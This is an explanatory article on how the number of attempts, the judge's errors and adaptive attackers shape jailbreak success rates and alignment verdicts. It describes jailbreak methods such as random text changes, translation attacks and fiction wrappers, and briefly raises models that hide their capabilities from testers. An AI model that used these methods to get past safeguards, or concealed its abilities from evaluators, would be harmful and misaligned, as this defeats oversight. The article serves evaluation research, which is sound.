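# How the strength of an evaluator's search determines alignment verdicts

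## What an evaluator's search is and why its strength matters

AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers test AI models to find out whether people can use them safely. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A tester might ask whether a model will explain how to make a poison, or whether it could break into a company's network. Nobody can answer such questions by reading the model, because it is a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody knows in general what each number does. So testers search for failures by trying prompts, tasks or made-up situations and watching for bad results.

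How hard evaluators search affects what they conclude. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms consistently get harmful behaviour out of the most advanced systems, and that testers sometimes miss vulnerabilities. A tester with a few hours and a chat window may find nothing wrong with a model that a better-equipped tester breaks. The two will be inclined to reach opposite conclusions about the safety of the same model.

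### The parts of a search

An evaluation of this kind is a search. It has a space of things to try, a way of choosing among them, and a budget, which is a stated limit on attempts, hours, money or compute. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides whether each attempt counts as a success. The evaluator then draws a conclusion, called the verdict, such as "safe" or "capable".

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested how readily Anthropic's Claude models would give instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. To search for questions that might draw out these instructions, they had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write candidates, and sampled 100,000 of them independently at random. One of their judges was a rule that counted an answer as useful instructions if it contained a certain keyword.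 A stricter rule would have produced a lower failure rate from the same answers. A rule can also be precise and still badly wrong. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine defining bad behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus".

Engineers who test self-driving cars and aircraft systems have long set up their problem in this way. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes how the engineer defines the property that the system should have, chooses a cost function and a search algorithm, and runs the algorithm until it finds a failure or has covered enough of the space of scenarios. The cost function scores how close each simulated scenario came to failure. For collision avoidance, the score is often the distance by which two vehicles missed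 each other. An algorithm that uses this score to look for ever closer misses can find a rare crash in far fewer simulations than one that draws scenarios at random.

Search strength is how much an evaluator's procedure can do to find a failure, and it depends on skill, access to the model and freedom of method as well as budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the testing team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly change the outcome. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) concludes more generally that a harm rate is a property of the model together with the procedure, the scoring rule, the sampling plan and the threat model (a statement of who might cause the failure, and with what access, skill and resources). Changing any of these other factors can therefore change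 the rate even if the model stays the same.

### Where evaluators search

Four practices have this structure, though the people who work on them do not always compare notes.

Red-teaming is the attempt to make a model misbehave, often with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safety training. Red-teamers can adapt what they try to the system they are testing, whereas a fixed benchmark uses the same tests for every system.

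Capability elicitation is the work of getting a model to show an ability it already has. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws in one class. With better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), it exploited 71% when allowed a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

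In probing, a researcher searches the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The researcher does this by training a probe, a smaller model that predicts a property from those activations.

In metamer studies, researchers search for pairs of inputs that a model represents almost identically, then test whether people find them alike. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise and adjusted it until a model's activations matched those for a real image or sound. When they matched activations at a late stage of the model, people often could not recognise the result.

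### Existence and absence

One success is enough to prove an existence claim. If a prompt makes a model write working malware, later refusals don't change the fact that such a prompt exists. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teamers often want only this kind of "existence proof", not an estimate of how often the behavior occurs. Completing a task once likewise shows that a model is able to do it, provided that the judge scored the attempt correctly. For this reason, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) separates the upper bound of what an AI agent can achieve from its average performance, and calls for large samples only when measuring the average.

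To prove an absence claim by testing, such as the claim that no prompt produces malware, an evaluator would have to try every prompt. If a model reads text in fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^50 possible prompts that are ten fragments long. Corso and colleagues describe an alternative called formal verification, in which an engineer uses mathematical reasoning about a system's internals to prove something about all inputs at once. It works for small neural networks, but they judge networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for it. Evaluators of such networks therefore generally have to test a sample of prompts, which can increase their confidence that a behavior is absent but can't prove it.

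A clean result still rules things out. If a model produces harm on 1% of prompts of some kind, it has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without a harmful answer. Kaur uses this figure to argue that benchmarks of ordinary size can support definite conclusions about common harms. An evaluator may conclude that the rate is probably below 1% for prompts of that kind, as scored by that judge. How far the result should shift anyone's belief also depends on how often a safer model would pass the same test. The rate could be as low as 0.01%, or a different kind of prompt could produce harm every time.

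More attempts with the same instrument do not help against a model that conceals what it can do. Mahran (2026) explains why in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, using a formal model of testing. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart has to treat them alike, but a model that can tell them apart can answer as though it could not. Behaviour can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but cannot show that it lacks one unless the model cooperates. On this account, the evaluator has to find an instrument that separates more cases.

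### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt to make a model fail works with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The model withstands one attempt with probability 1 − *p* and withstands *N* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that the evaluator sees at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The chance of at least one success grows quickly with the number of attempts, even when *p* is small. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a request that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

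Suppose model A fails with probability 0.001 per attempt and model B with probability 0.00001, so A is a hundred times as likely to fail.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure, model A | Chance of at least one failure, model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | over 99.9% |

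Both models will almost certainly pass if an evaluator makes one attempt, and both will almost certainly fail if the evaluator makes a million. The test can distinguish them only between those extremes. It does so best at around 4,650 attempts, where A fails 99% of the time and B less than 5%. A million attempts is therefore much worse than a thousand for choosing between these two models, even though it is a much stronger search.

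The problem with the strongest searches comes from the pass/fail rule. An evaluator who counted failures over a million attempts would expect about 1,000 from A and about 10 from B, and could easily rank them. A verdict that depends only on whether any attempt caused a failure loses this information, and many people report jailbreaks this way.

In real attempts, some requests are much more likely to succeed than others, so a single *p* represents a range of values. Human attackers also learn from each refusal. Neither complication changes the direction of the effect. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that models that look robust when each request is tried once can fail rapidly as the number of attempts grows.

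### Four questions in one

People who ask whether a model is safe may mean any of four questions, and a search that answers one can be nearly useless for the others.

Nearly every language model can probably fail on some input. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) presents a proof, within a particular mathematical framework, that if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, and longer prompts can do so with higher probability. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it leaves such prompts in place. The theorem does not show an attacker how to find them, and it gives no reason to prefer one model to another if every model shares the weakness.

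Whether an attacker can make a model fail depends on who the attacker is. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an evaluator who finds nothing can clear a model of misuse risk only if the evaluator is better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a nation-state. A search budget suited to testing against amateurs would be far too small for testing against a nation-state.

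An evaluator may want to know how often a model fails in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking it. Jones and colleagues observe that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If ordinary requests caused failures at model B's rate, a test of 1,000 requests would show no failures 99 times out of 100, yet a billion requests would produce about 10,000. When requests differ in their risk, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability that request *i* causes a failure. Jones and colleagues find that the few riskiest requests often account for much of that chance. Corso and colleagues rightly separate this task from the search for a single failure, because a clever search can find a crash that would happen once in a thousand years of driving.

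An evaluator may want to know whether a model has a given internal property, such as holding some piece of knowledge or grouping images as people do, regardless of what it has done so far. Probes and metamers address this directly, but the limit on absence claims applies to them too. Mahran notes that when a probe gives the same reading for two different internal states, that reading is consistent with either.

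Four different searches for failures in the same model can give four different results. For example, a string of gibberish might break the model, but no amateur would find that string in a month. Ordinary users might never see a failure, even though dangerous knowledge is still present in the model's activations. One evaluator could call this model unsafe and another could call it safe, and both may have done good work.

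### False reassurance and false alarm

One of the two ways a verdict can be wrong is false reassurance, which means clearing a model that has the fault. A weak search makes this error more likely. Even with 1,000 attempts, an evaluator will clear model A 37% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, reports that in earlier research on attacks against machine-learning systems, building a robust defence often looked "deceptively easy" when researchers tested their defences only against fixed attackers or attackers with little compute.

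A false alarm occurs when an evaluator finds a fault in a model that doesn't have it. Sometimes the cause is a bad test item. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that they included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers this request has done nothing wrong, but the scoring rule counts the model as broken.

A strong search can also raise a subtler false alarm, in which people read a correct result too broadly. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) searched for images that a model represents alike, and added a term to the search that rewarded images for looking as different as possible to people. Every model then appeared to have almost nothing in common with human vision. The result correctly shows that each model confuses some images that people would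 never confuse, but it doesn't describe how the model treats images in general. Similarly, a search of a million attempts shows that Model B can fail, but it would be wrong to conclude that an attacker with fifty tries will break it.

### The missing measure of difficulty

Evaluators could avoid much of this confusion if they had a standard unit for how hard a model is to break. Research on image classifiers had something close to one. In that research, an attacker alters a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, and researchers agreed to limit the alteration with a norm, a mathematical measure of its size. A common limit allows each pixel to change by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the label "dog" would be correct. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for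 LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe robustness within such a limit as necessary but not sufficient for overall robustness. Still, the shared limit let researchers compare methods on the same terms.

With language models, the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt led to it. The attacker can invent a role-play, append a line of gibberish or, with access to the weights, retrain the model. Rando and colleagues add that "harmful" has no formal definition either, so the judge is as poorly defined as the space of possible attacks.

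Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that the field has no consensus on how to define difficulty for language models. Researchers instead run a set of existing attacks and rank a model higher if the attacks break it less often or need more steps to do so. The attacks seldom run on equal budgets. Most papers report one setting per attack, typically the one with the highest success rate their resources allow, so two published figures can differ because one team searched longer.

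## Repeated attempts and the errors of the judge

Comparing a short search with a long one requires knowing how quickly successes accumulate. Researchers usually track this with ASR@N, the attack success rate at *N*, which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, the formula for repeated attempts could be used to predict ASR@N for any *N* from ASR@1. But a model may comply with one harmful request in half of all attempts and with another in one of ten thousand, and ASR@1 gives only the average of these rates.

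Suppose that three models each have an ASR@1 of 1% but differ in which requests carry the risk.

| Chance of success per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% for every request | 1% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 2% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 10% for a tenth of the requests, zero for the rest | 1% | 10% | 10% |

An evaluator who tried each request once would rate the three models as equally safe. To predict what a persistent attacker will achieve, the evaluator needs to know how the chance of success varies across requests, and above all how many requests have a chance close to zero.

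### From an observed curve to a law

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the text of a request, such as switching capital letters and shuffling characters, and sent altered versions to the model until a judge flagged a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them when asked once in the original wording. With random changes, the attack success rate was 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. A prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so much of the success came from luck in the model's sampling.

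The negative logarithm of ASR@N fell roughly as a power of *N*. Hughes and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 1,000 attempts on text requests and used it to forecast ASR@10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They had no theory to explain the curve's shape.

Feng and colleagues supply one. Write θ for the probability that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. They assume that θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with a density proportional to

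θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

A smaller α means that more requests have a success probability per attempt near zero, and a smaller β means that more have one near one.

Averaging the chance of withstanding *N* attempts, (1 − θ)^*N*, over all requests gives the share that nobody has broken:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − θ)^*N* × θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1) dθ / B(α, β) = B(α, β + *N*) / B(α, β)

Here B is the Beta function, the constant that makes the density add up to 1. The extra factor (1 − θ)^*N* only raises an exponent that is already there, so the integral keeps its form, with β + *N* in place of β. As *N* grows, B(α, β + *N*) shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α). This gives the law:

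1 − ASR@N ≈ *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β.

α alone determines how fast the share of unbroken requests falls as attempts increase. After *N* attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with θ below about 1/*N*. In a Beta distribution, the share of requests below a small value *x* is proportional to *x*^α, so the share below 1/*N* is proportional to *N*^(−α). The hardest requests therefore determine the shape of the curve at large budgets, whereas ASR@1 mostly reflects the easy ones.

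If α is 1, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share to a tenth. If α is 0.4, they cut it to 40% of what it was, and if α is 0.1, only to 79%. A small α thus means slow growth. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

### Forecasting from a small sample

To avoid estimating *C*, Feng and colleagues start from a success rate that they have already measured at a small budget *n*. Their "anchored" estimator is

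ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each request and finds an ASR@100 of 40%, so the unbroken share is 60%. If α is 0.4, the unbroken share at 1,000 attempts will be 0.6 × (0.1)^0.4, or about 24%, and ASR@1,000 will be about 76%. If α is 0.1, the unbroken share will be 0.6 × (0.1)^0.1, or about 48%, and ASR@1,000 will be about 52%.

The gap between the models is wider at higher ASRs. Solving the same equation for *N* gives the number of attempts per request that an attacker would need to reach an ASR of 95%. This is about 50,000 when α is 0.4, which a determined attacker could make, and about six trillion when α is 0.1. Yet both models would have the same score in a report that gave only ASR@100.

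The evaluator has to estimate α from the number of successes at each request. Feng and colleagues do this by finding the Beta distribution that makes the whole set of counts most probable. With this method, a request with no successes in 100 attempts may still have a small positive θ. Taking each observed rate at face value would set that θ to zero, which implies that the request will never succeed and makes the forecast for large budgets too low.

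They tested the method on all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests to measure the true ASR@1,000, then predicted it from 100 of those attempts per request. The anchored estimator had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, and its largest error was about six points. The naive method's mean absolute error was 12.04 points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the anchored estimator, but the 12 errors in its table of results average 1.66.)

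Their analysis also bears on how to divide a limited number of attempts among requests. In a simulation with a total of 10,000 attempts, they estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. An evaluator who wants to forecast should therefore add requests before adding attempts per request, although HarmBench has only 159 requests.

The forecast depends on the Beta assumption. Nine of the 12 combinations passed a test of fit. Among the others, some had more requests with success rates near zero or one than the fitted distribution allowed. A Beta distribution also gives no request a success rate of exactly zero, so the law implies that ASR@N always approaches 100%. That would be badly wrong for two of the three imaginary models in the table above. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fixed share of requests can never succeed and ASR@N levels off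 below 100%. But 100 attempts aren't enough to distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, so a small sample gives little information about where ASR@N levels off.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Each fitted α applies to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so two attacks on the same model can have very different values. Feng and colleagues compared random text changes with an attack that appends machine-generated text to the request, both against GPT-4.1-mini. The appended text was more effective on a single attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the ASR was 75% for the appended text and 93% for the random changes.

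The fitted distributions explain the reversal. They imply average success rates per attempt of about 27% for the appended text and 15% for the random changes. However, α is only 0.16 for the appended text, compared with 0.37 for the random changes. The appended text works almost every time on some requests and almost never on many others, so repeating it gains little. The random changes work less often on average but leave fewer requests with almost no chance of success.

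In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, reversed when both had the same limit on answers. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request first scored 64%, with five parallel searches and up to 25 answers per request. An attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story scored 32% with one answer per request. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five answers, which limited the rewriting attack to a single search, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%.

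This is weaker evidence about budgets than the result on GPT-4.1-mini, because cutting five searches to one also changes which rewordings the attack explores, and because Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment only once, on 50 requests. But someone who read only the original comparison would have concluded that rewriting was twice as effective, even though it had up to 25 times as many chances.

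### Whether the exponent stays fixed

A forecast with a fixed α assumes that every tenfold increase in attempts breaks the same fraction of the requests still unbroken. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that later increases break a larger fraction. Biroli gives each request a "barrier", the negative natural logarithm of its success probability. A barrier of 3 corresponds to one success in about 20 attempts, and a barrier of 7 to one in about 1,100. The idea comes from the physics of glasses, where particles escape from traps through random jolts. Biroli proposes that barriers roughly follow a bell curve across requests, which makes the success probabilities roughly log-normal.

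The two proposals differ in how many extremely hard requests they allow. The far end of a bell curve thins out faster than any power law, so an attacker with a large budget who works through the hard requests will find fewer and fewer harder ones. Biroli derives an exponent that rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of *N*, rather than a fixed α.

To test this, Biroli used five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Only two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were tested with the full 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests. Most attempts added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which requires access to those numbers. A smaller run with random changes to the text produced barriers with the same general shape.

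On the 7-billion-parameter model, as scored by the stricter of two judges, the exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.24 at 100, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. With an exponent of 0.24, 58% of the unbroken requests remain unbroken after ten times as many attempts, compared with 22% for an exponent of 0.65. The exponent in Feng and colleagues' exact formula also climbs towards α until *N* is well above β, so a rise at small budgets is consistent with the formula. A rise that continues into the thousands of attempts is harder to reconcile with it.

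Biroli also fitted both laws to data from up to 100 altered versions of each request and compared their forecasts for up to 10,000. Under the main judge, the log-normal law's forecast of the unbroken share was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, while the Beta law's was off by about 1.7 on the smaller model and nearly 2 on the larger. Earlier results are consistent with this. Hughes and colleagues found their forecasts consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates, and Feng and colleagues note that their errors are more often underestimates than overestimates. A rising exponent would produce both patterns.

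The evidence for the log-normal law is good but narrow. It comes from long runs with two small models from one family, and nobody knows whether the barriers of a large commercial model with additional filters follow a bell curve. The forecast also required more answers than the attempts it predicted. Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 altered versions, or 30,000 answers per request, to predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts, while Feng and colleagues needed 100 attempts to predict 1,000.

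The size of the disagreement between the two laws depends on what is being measured. On the 3-billion-parameter model, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. By the time they diverged, fewer than one request in a thousand remained unbroken, so ASR@N was above 99.9% under either law. On the larger model with the stricter judge, about 6% of requests remained unbroken after 10,000 attempts. There, a forecast off by the Beta law's typical factor of 1.7 would miss ASR@N by about four percentage points.

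The laws differ much more on how many attempts it takes to break nearly every request. For the earlier model with an ASR@100 of 40%, if the exponent stays at 0.4, an attacker needs about 2.8 million attempts per request to bring the unbroken share down to 1%. If the exponent instead averages 0.4 over the first tenfold increase in attempts, 0.6 over the second and 0.8 over the third, about 100,000 attempts are enough. In that case, a developer who relied on the fixed exponent would overestimate the attempts needed almost thirtyfold. Extrapolating by a factor of ten seems reasonably safe under either law, but a claim that a model would withstand millions of attempts needs evidence about the requests that are hardest to break.

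A finite set of requests limits any such evidence. Once an attacker has made enough attempts to break even the hardest request in the set, the rest of the curve describes that single request. Its chance of surviving falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Biroli argues that this explains the exponential phase other researchers reported at large numbers of attempts. For the 3-billion-parameter model and the main judge, the curve reached this limit after only about 100 attempts, even with 400 requests. Beyond that point, the curve no longer shows how the model would treat other requests, even if it looks smooth.

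### How a judge's mistakes accumulate

Both laws assume that each attempt is scored correctly. In large experiments the judge is nearly always a rule or another model, because nobody can read millions of answers. Each additional attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

Suppose that a judge marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and that its errors are independent. If an attacker tries a request 100 times and every attempt fails, the judge will still report at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At 1,000 attempts a false success is practically certain, so a model that never fails can appear to fail on nearly every request.

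Missed successes do less damage to ASR@N. Let *p* be the true probability of success per attempt, *t* the judge's true positive rate (the share of real successes that it flags) and *f* its false positive rate (the share of failures that it flags). The probability that it flags a given attempt is

*t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If the judge has no false positives (*f* = 0) and catches half of the real successes (*t* = 50%), the attacker needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same reported result. The false positive rate has a much larger effect when successes are rare. Suppose 0.1% of attempts succeed (*p*), and the judge flags 90% of successes (*t*) and 1% of failures (*f*). It then flags about 1.1% of all attempts, and about nine-tenths of those flags are wrong. Over 100 attempts, the true chance of at least one success is 9.5%, but the reported chance is about 67%.

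The assumption of independence matters because a judge that errs at a similar rate on every request will, given enough attempts, produce a false positive on all of them. If its false positives occur only on a few requests whose answers confuse it, more attempts won't produce them on the others. An evaluator can't tell which is the case from the judge's overall accuracy.

Even with a single attempt per request, a judge can create a difference between two models that are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole set of requests. If the true success rate is *s*, the expected measured rate is

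*t* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge scores 80% of the answers from each system correctly. Yet the measured success rate is 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, but catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the second. The accuracy figure doesn't show that the judge produces more false positives on the first system and misses more successes on the second.

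Someone who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate as (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*), which gives 50% for both systems. But the error rates must be measured on the same system's answers to the same kind of attack, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that researchers seldom report them in that detail. They also cite a study in which which of two models looked safer depended on the judge. Under a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a language model judged the answers, the figures were 64% and 36%.

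### One set of attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the judge can affect the results by running eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), with 50 harmful requests for each. They scored the answers in three ways. A keyword rule counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences gave each answer a risk score. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, scored each answer using the written instructions of StrongREJECT, which cover whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

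One attack translates requests into languages with little training data. Across the three models, it succeeded 96.0% of the time under the keyword rule, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the StrongREJECT instructions. It was the best of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the worst by the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives the attacker nothing useful.

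Averaged over all eight attacks, the success rates were 68.3% under the keyword rule, 20.0% under the classifier and 26.8% under Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions. The classifier was a little stricter than Qwen3-30B on average, but not on every attack. The science-fiction story never succeeded according to the classifier and succeeded 37.3% of the time according to Qwen3-30B, while the translation attack had a higher success rate under the classifier. Because the gap between the judges varies by attack, no constant correction could convert one judge's figures into another's.

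In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B the 50 requests in their original wording, with no attack. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero under all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. The answers included incoherent text that contained words from the request.

Repetition and judge error both contribute to these figures, and it is hard to separate them. If Qwen3-30B scored all 100 answers to each request, a false positive rate of only 0.7% would produce the entire 50%. A manual check makes that unlikely. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success, which largely agrees with Qwen3-30B. The check was informal and had no written criteria, but it suggests that a model that refused every request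 when asked once would have complied with roughly two in five if asked 100 times. The keyword rule's result of 100% is very weak evidence, since the rule counts any answer without a stock refusal as a success.

### How accurate the judges are

Most researchers now use better judges than the keyword rule. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges that recur in recent work against human labels on two sets of answers, one of 400 and one of 330. Five of the six need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would mostly reflect their scoring methods.

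JADES was the most accurate judge. It splits a harmful request into sub-questions, scores how well the answer addresses each and adds up the results. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the answers in one set and 95.2% in the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came next on both sets. The judge from JailbreakBench, which asks a language model for a single overall decision, classified 85.5% of the answers in the smaller set correctly, but only 64.7% of those it flagged as jailbreaks were real successes.

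If the lowest of these false positive rates, 3.9%, applied to every attempt, a judge would report at least one false success within ten attempts 33% of the time, and within 100 attempts 98% of the time. The real figures are probably lower, because the set that produced the 3.9% leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to score and make up most of the failures when an attacker keeps trying a cautious model. Each set also came from a team that had built one of the six judges, though JADES did best on both. Mu measured accuracy on single answers in sets where real successes are common (73 of the 330 answers in the smaller set). If only one answer in 1,000 were a success and the judge had a false positive rate of 3.9%, about 39 of every 40 answers it flagged would be failures.

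In a real search of that length, Biroli used two judges to score the same four million answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The main judge was Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier, and the stricter one was the classifier that accompanies HarmBench. By Granite Guardian's scores, all 400 requests succeeded within 10,000 attempts, for an ASR of 100%. By the HarmBench classifier's scores, the ASR was about 99%. When Biroli counted only the answers that both judges flagged, the ASR fell to 90%, with 39 requests unbroken.

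A human check of 500 answers, blind to the judges' scores, found that only 14% of the answers Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. On the 20 hardest requests, only two of the 97 answers that Granite Guardian alone had flagged were harmful. The apparent success of the longest searches on these requests was almost entirely judge error.

The true figure may not be 90%. The same check found that three of 96 answers that both judges had passed were harmful. The judges passed 3.8 million answers, so at that rate they would have missed more than 100,000 harmful ones, several times as many as they caught. Some of the 39 unbroken requests may well have succeeded. A sample of 96 is too small to settle the number, but requiring both judges to agree evidently reduces false positives and increases misses.

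These errors also bear on the dispute about the exponent. A judge with a steady false positive rate will eventually flag every request, so the reported unbroken share will fall exponentially. On a graph, this looks like a rising exponent, so judge error could in principle have produced the drift. When Biroli repeated the analysis with the stricter labels to test this, the exponent still rose and the log-normal law still gave the better forecasts. Judge error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it does account for much of Granite Guardian's verdicts on the hardest requests.

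Hughes and colleagues dealt with false positives by reading every answer that their judge had flagged and discarding the mistakes, but this meant they could miss successes. Their search stopped at the first flag, so when they rejected a flagged answer, they counted the request as unbroken even though further attempts might have succeeded. As a result, the curves for some models levelled off, which could give the false impression that more attempts would eventually stop helping. An evaluator can avoid this by resuming the search whenever a human reader rejects a flag, and by reading a sample of the answers that the judge did not flag.

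## Attackers that adapt to the model

The laws for repeated attempts assume that each request keeps the same chance of success throughout the search. This assumption suits an attacker who makes random changes to a prompt and tries again. An attacker who reads each reply before writing the next prompt can raise that chance, so a law fitted to the early attempts may underestimate how often later ones succeed.

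*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker, built at OpenAI, that learned to extract a PIN from a model by something close to binary search. Guessing a four-digit PIN at random takes about 5,000 guesses on average. If each reply reveals whether the PIN is higher or lower than the guess, 14 guesses are always enough, because each one halves the remaining range.

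They also compared independent and adaptive search. A language model tried to make another model break an instruction from its developer. In one condition it made its attempts independently, and in the other it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Success rose with the number of queries in both conditions, but the attacker that saw its results did better with the same number of queries, especially at larger budgets, so repetition can't explain the difference.

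A fixed list of prompts is also weak because developers can train their models to refuse whatever is on it. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports 40 trials in which hand-written versions of published attacks were used against recent models that operate a computer. None worked, although one of the original attacks had succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-4o. The paper's explanation is that the exact wording, which an algorithm had found in the original attack, matters more than the type of trick, and that hand-written imitations resemble text the models have learned to reject. It doesn't conclude that the newer models are safe.

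### How the search learns

*The Attacker Moves Second* describes adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next batch. People do this by trial and error. An algorithm with access to the model's weights can calculate which small changes to the input would raise the score. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding its successes. In an evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the best candidates so far.

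If a score records only success or failure, the attacker can't tell which failed attempt came closest, and the search becomes close to random. The researchers therefore had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10 and comment on it. When they tested filters that block suspicious inputs, they also gave the attacker the filter's confidence score, though an outsider might see only a refusal. So search strength depends on the feedback available to the attacker as well as the number of attempts.

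The judge's mistakes are also more dangerous when an attacker learns from its score, because the attacker is rewarded for finding them, while independent attempts run into them at a steady rate. In one of the researchers' experiments, the attacker found that repeating a phrase many times raised its score without revealing any real weakness in the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

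*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) shows how large the error can be. The researchers ran five copies of a small model as a team that shared successful attacks and developed new ones from the best over 15 generations. GPT-4o, acting as judge, counted 40% of the 225 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers then read every flagged answer and found no usable harmful content. Many were refusals that followed the requested format. This was a single pass by one person, but two automated graders with stricter instructions also found rates far below 40%, at 5% and 12%.

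### Twelve published defences

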